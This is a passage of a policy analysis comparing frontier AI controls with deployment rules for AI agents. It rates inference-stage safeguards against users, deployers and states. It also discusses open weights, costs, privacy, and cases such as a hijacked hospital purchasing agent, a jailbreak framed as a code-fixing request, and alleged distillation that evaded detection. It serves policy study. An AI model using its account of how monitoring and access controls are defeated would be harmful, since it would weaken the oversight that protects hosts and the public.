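Fifteen of the mechanisms already use commercial technology. Two others would take two or three years of engineering, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. Commercial use does not make a mechanism reliable enough for a regulator. For example, providers already report how a model performed in tests, but none signs the results in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering.

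The ratings become much less encouraging when Ansari considers who might try to defeat each mechanism. The analysis covers developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of capability. The results for users and deployers show how quickly protection falls:

| Opponent's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
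| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Here, a highly capable deployer means a state that runs the model on its own servers. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against such a deployer, mostly because they need a cooperative platform. The other three offer partial protection: limits on requests, signed tool calls, and secure hardware that proves which model is running.

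Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but not safeguards that run outside it on someone else's system. If the hospital's vendor fine-tuned its model carelessly, the model might then pay a fraudster, but the payment service would still enforce the $20,000 daily limit.

These findings are largely Ansari's own judgement. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms for readiness. The raters' agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

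Nobody besides Ansari checked the ratings of how well each control works against different opponents, and some of them look odd. Ansari rates secure hardware as adequate against a moderately capable fine-tuner but only partly effective against a less capable one, who should be easier to stop. Ansari also gathered the evidence by searching four large providers' documentation for keywords instead of reading it all. The exact counts in the table are therefore uncertain. The conclusion about states is more secure because it follows from how the controls work. Suspending an account doesn't stop a state that can do without one.

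### How the controls affect different actors

The two kinds of control work on different people. The table compares their likely effects on five actors.

| Actor | Frontier controls | Deployment rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company** | Provide a better-tested model, but may suddenly cut off access | Mostly confirm what it already does, at some cost in paperwork |
| **Careless deployer** | Do little, since even a well-tested model can misuse excessive permissions | Can require narrow permissions, spending limits and backups |
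| **Criminal using a hosted model** | Can make the model refuse more requests before release | Can make the host check accounts, detect misuse and cut off access |
| **User of open weights** | Can prevent publication, but do little afterwards | Bind a law-abiding user; a criminal can ignore them |
| **Foreign state** | Can delay it and raise its costs, and protect weights from theft | Do little if it runs its own model; a host can detect it if it uses a hosted one |

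Deployment rules have the clearest advantage over frontier controls when the deployer is careless. For example, a rule that kept backups out of the agent's reach would have helped PocketOS. Frontier controls usually offer more protection against a foreign state, because it can ignore another country's rules on deployers.

One exception is the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in 2025, which used hosted Claude even though it presumably had other options. A state may prefer a better hosted model and accept the risk of detection. It may also want only the model's answers. Just Security notes that the debate over chips and weights has largely overlooked this.

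Criminal use of a hosted model is a problem for both frontier controls and deployment rules. Testing before release can reveal that a model helps with hacking, but criminals keep looking for ways around its safeguards. The host can respond to new methods if it watches for them.

### What rules on hosts miss

Open-weight models limit what rules on hosts can achieve. An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose 10,000 agents are at work and 100 of them are malicious. Of all the agents, 90% run on hosted models, but 80% of the malicious ones run on open weights:

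| | On hosted models | On open weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious agents | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A rule on hosts would cover 90% of all agents but only 20% of the malicious ones. It could still prevent many accidents. If careless mistakes were equally common on hosted and open-weight models, the rule would cover 90% of the agents making them. It would do much less about crime, especially if criminals switched to open-weight models. If ten of the 20 malicious users on hosted models did so, the rule could stop only the other ten.

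Counting agents could also understate the rule's value if hosted models are more powerful. Suppose each malicious agent on a hosted model causes five times as much damage as one on open weights. The 20 hosted agents would then cause 100 units of damage and the other 80 would cause 80, so the rule would cover 56% of the total (100 ÷ 180). That share falls as open-weight models catch up. Stout reports that even sceptical reviewers considered Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, "pretty much on par" with the best publicly available models of early 2026.

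Stout points to several legal obstacles to banning such models after their release. Putting a Chinese developer on the US trade blacklist restricts exports to it but doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. The export regulations generally don't cover freely published software. The emergency-powers law also exempts informational materials, and courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that strict rules on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

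Some controls still work on agents that run on open weights. The hospital's limits on permissions and payments would work even if its vendor had downloaded the model. Against a criminal's agent, the useful controls are at the target. The hospital can fix its software, and the supplier can ask for proof of authority before accepting a large order. These defences also work against people and ordinary malicious programs.

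### What the controls cost

The cost of regulation depends heavily on how many companies it covers. A frontier law might cover ten developers, whereas a law on deployers could cover every hospital, bank and shop that uses an agent. Much of the extra cost comes from making each of them repeat the same work. To use invented figures again, suppose testing the purchasing agent for hijacking costs $40,000. If all 200 hospital groups had to commission the test, they would spend $8 million. If the vendor tested the agent once and each group spent $5,000 checking its own permissions, the total would be $1.04 million. A good deployment law would therefore make the vendor responsible for shared tests and have hospitals check only their local settings.

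Both approaches can put small companies at risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect people's access to jobs, healthcare and other services. They argue that it might have applied to a small business that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. By their own description, the bill exempted small businesses, but its definition of covered AI could still have burdened larger companies for no obvious benefit. On frontier rules, Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing may favour established developers, and Stout argues that a ban on open-weight models would protect a few large US firms from competition. A start-up that builds agents could then face higher prices and have fewer models to choose from.

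Deployment rules raise most of the privacy concerns. Ansari likens the legal issues of monitoring individual requests more to those of communications surveillance than to those of financial reporting. Google's cloud platform already keeps logs of requests and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy.

Goemans and colleagues suggest a narrower method for cloud providers. Staff would inspect a customer's records only if software had flagged possibly dangerous content and the customer's computing use had risen sharply. This would protect most customers' privacy, but it would miss many failures of ordinary agents, such as the hijacking that cancelled the hospital's 12 orders. The hospital could detect that attack from its own log without giving the cloud provider patients' names.

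Security rules can also slow down defenders. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had used the same model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws before the Commerce Department's order interrupted access. This figure is second-hand, comes from a critic of the order, and doesn't show how many of the flaws had been fixed. But the conflict between security rules and defensive work is real, because Anthropic described the jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which a defender would also ask for.

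Deployment rules can cause similar delays. A hospital that followed the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks might not let one repair a vulnerable server. A host could reduce these delays by giving verified security teams access that it denies to anonymous users. That requires identity checks, so reducing the delays for defenders would also reduce privacy.

### Substitutes and dependencies

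Some controls can partly replace each other. Ansari compares the 20 inference mechanisms with hardware controls and finds that nine have a close counterpart. For example, a government can identify the customer who rents chips or the one who sends requests to a model, and it can require an off-switch in the hardware or in the hosting service. For these nine, Ansari argues that a rule at either stage gives comparable coverage if the activity of concern happens mainly at the stage the rule covers and developers have limited scope to replace training with inference.

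Qwen3-4B's results suggest that the second condition is already doubtful. Even when a frontier control and a deployment rule are close counterparts, they may provide different information. For example, a record of who rented 1,000 chips would not show whose agent cancelled the hospital's orders.

Seven mechanisms, including output filters, isolated environments and limits on an agent's tools, have no hardware counterpart. The hospital's payment limit does something no chip or training rule can, but it can't stop a spy from stealing model weights.

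In other cases, one control needs another to work. A rule that keeps a hospital's data in Spain depends on reliable evidence of where the chips are. A host's power to suspend users depends on keeping the weights secure. Testing before release depends on information from later use. If the hospital's vendor finds that a new scaffold makes a model much better at breaking into websites, the model provider needs to know so that it can test the model again.

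In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and had gained access to export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If this account is correct, Moonshot got around both the chip controls and Anthropic's checks on its customers, then published the model's weights. Anthropic could close the accounts involved, but people could still use Kimi K3 without an Anthropic account.
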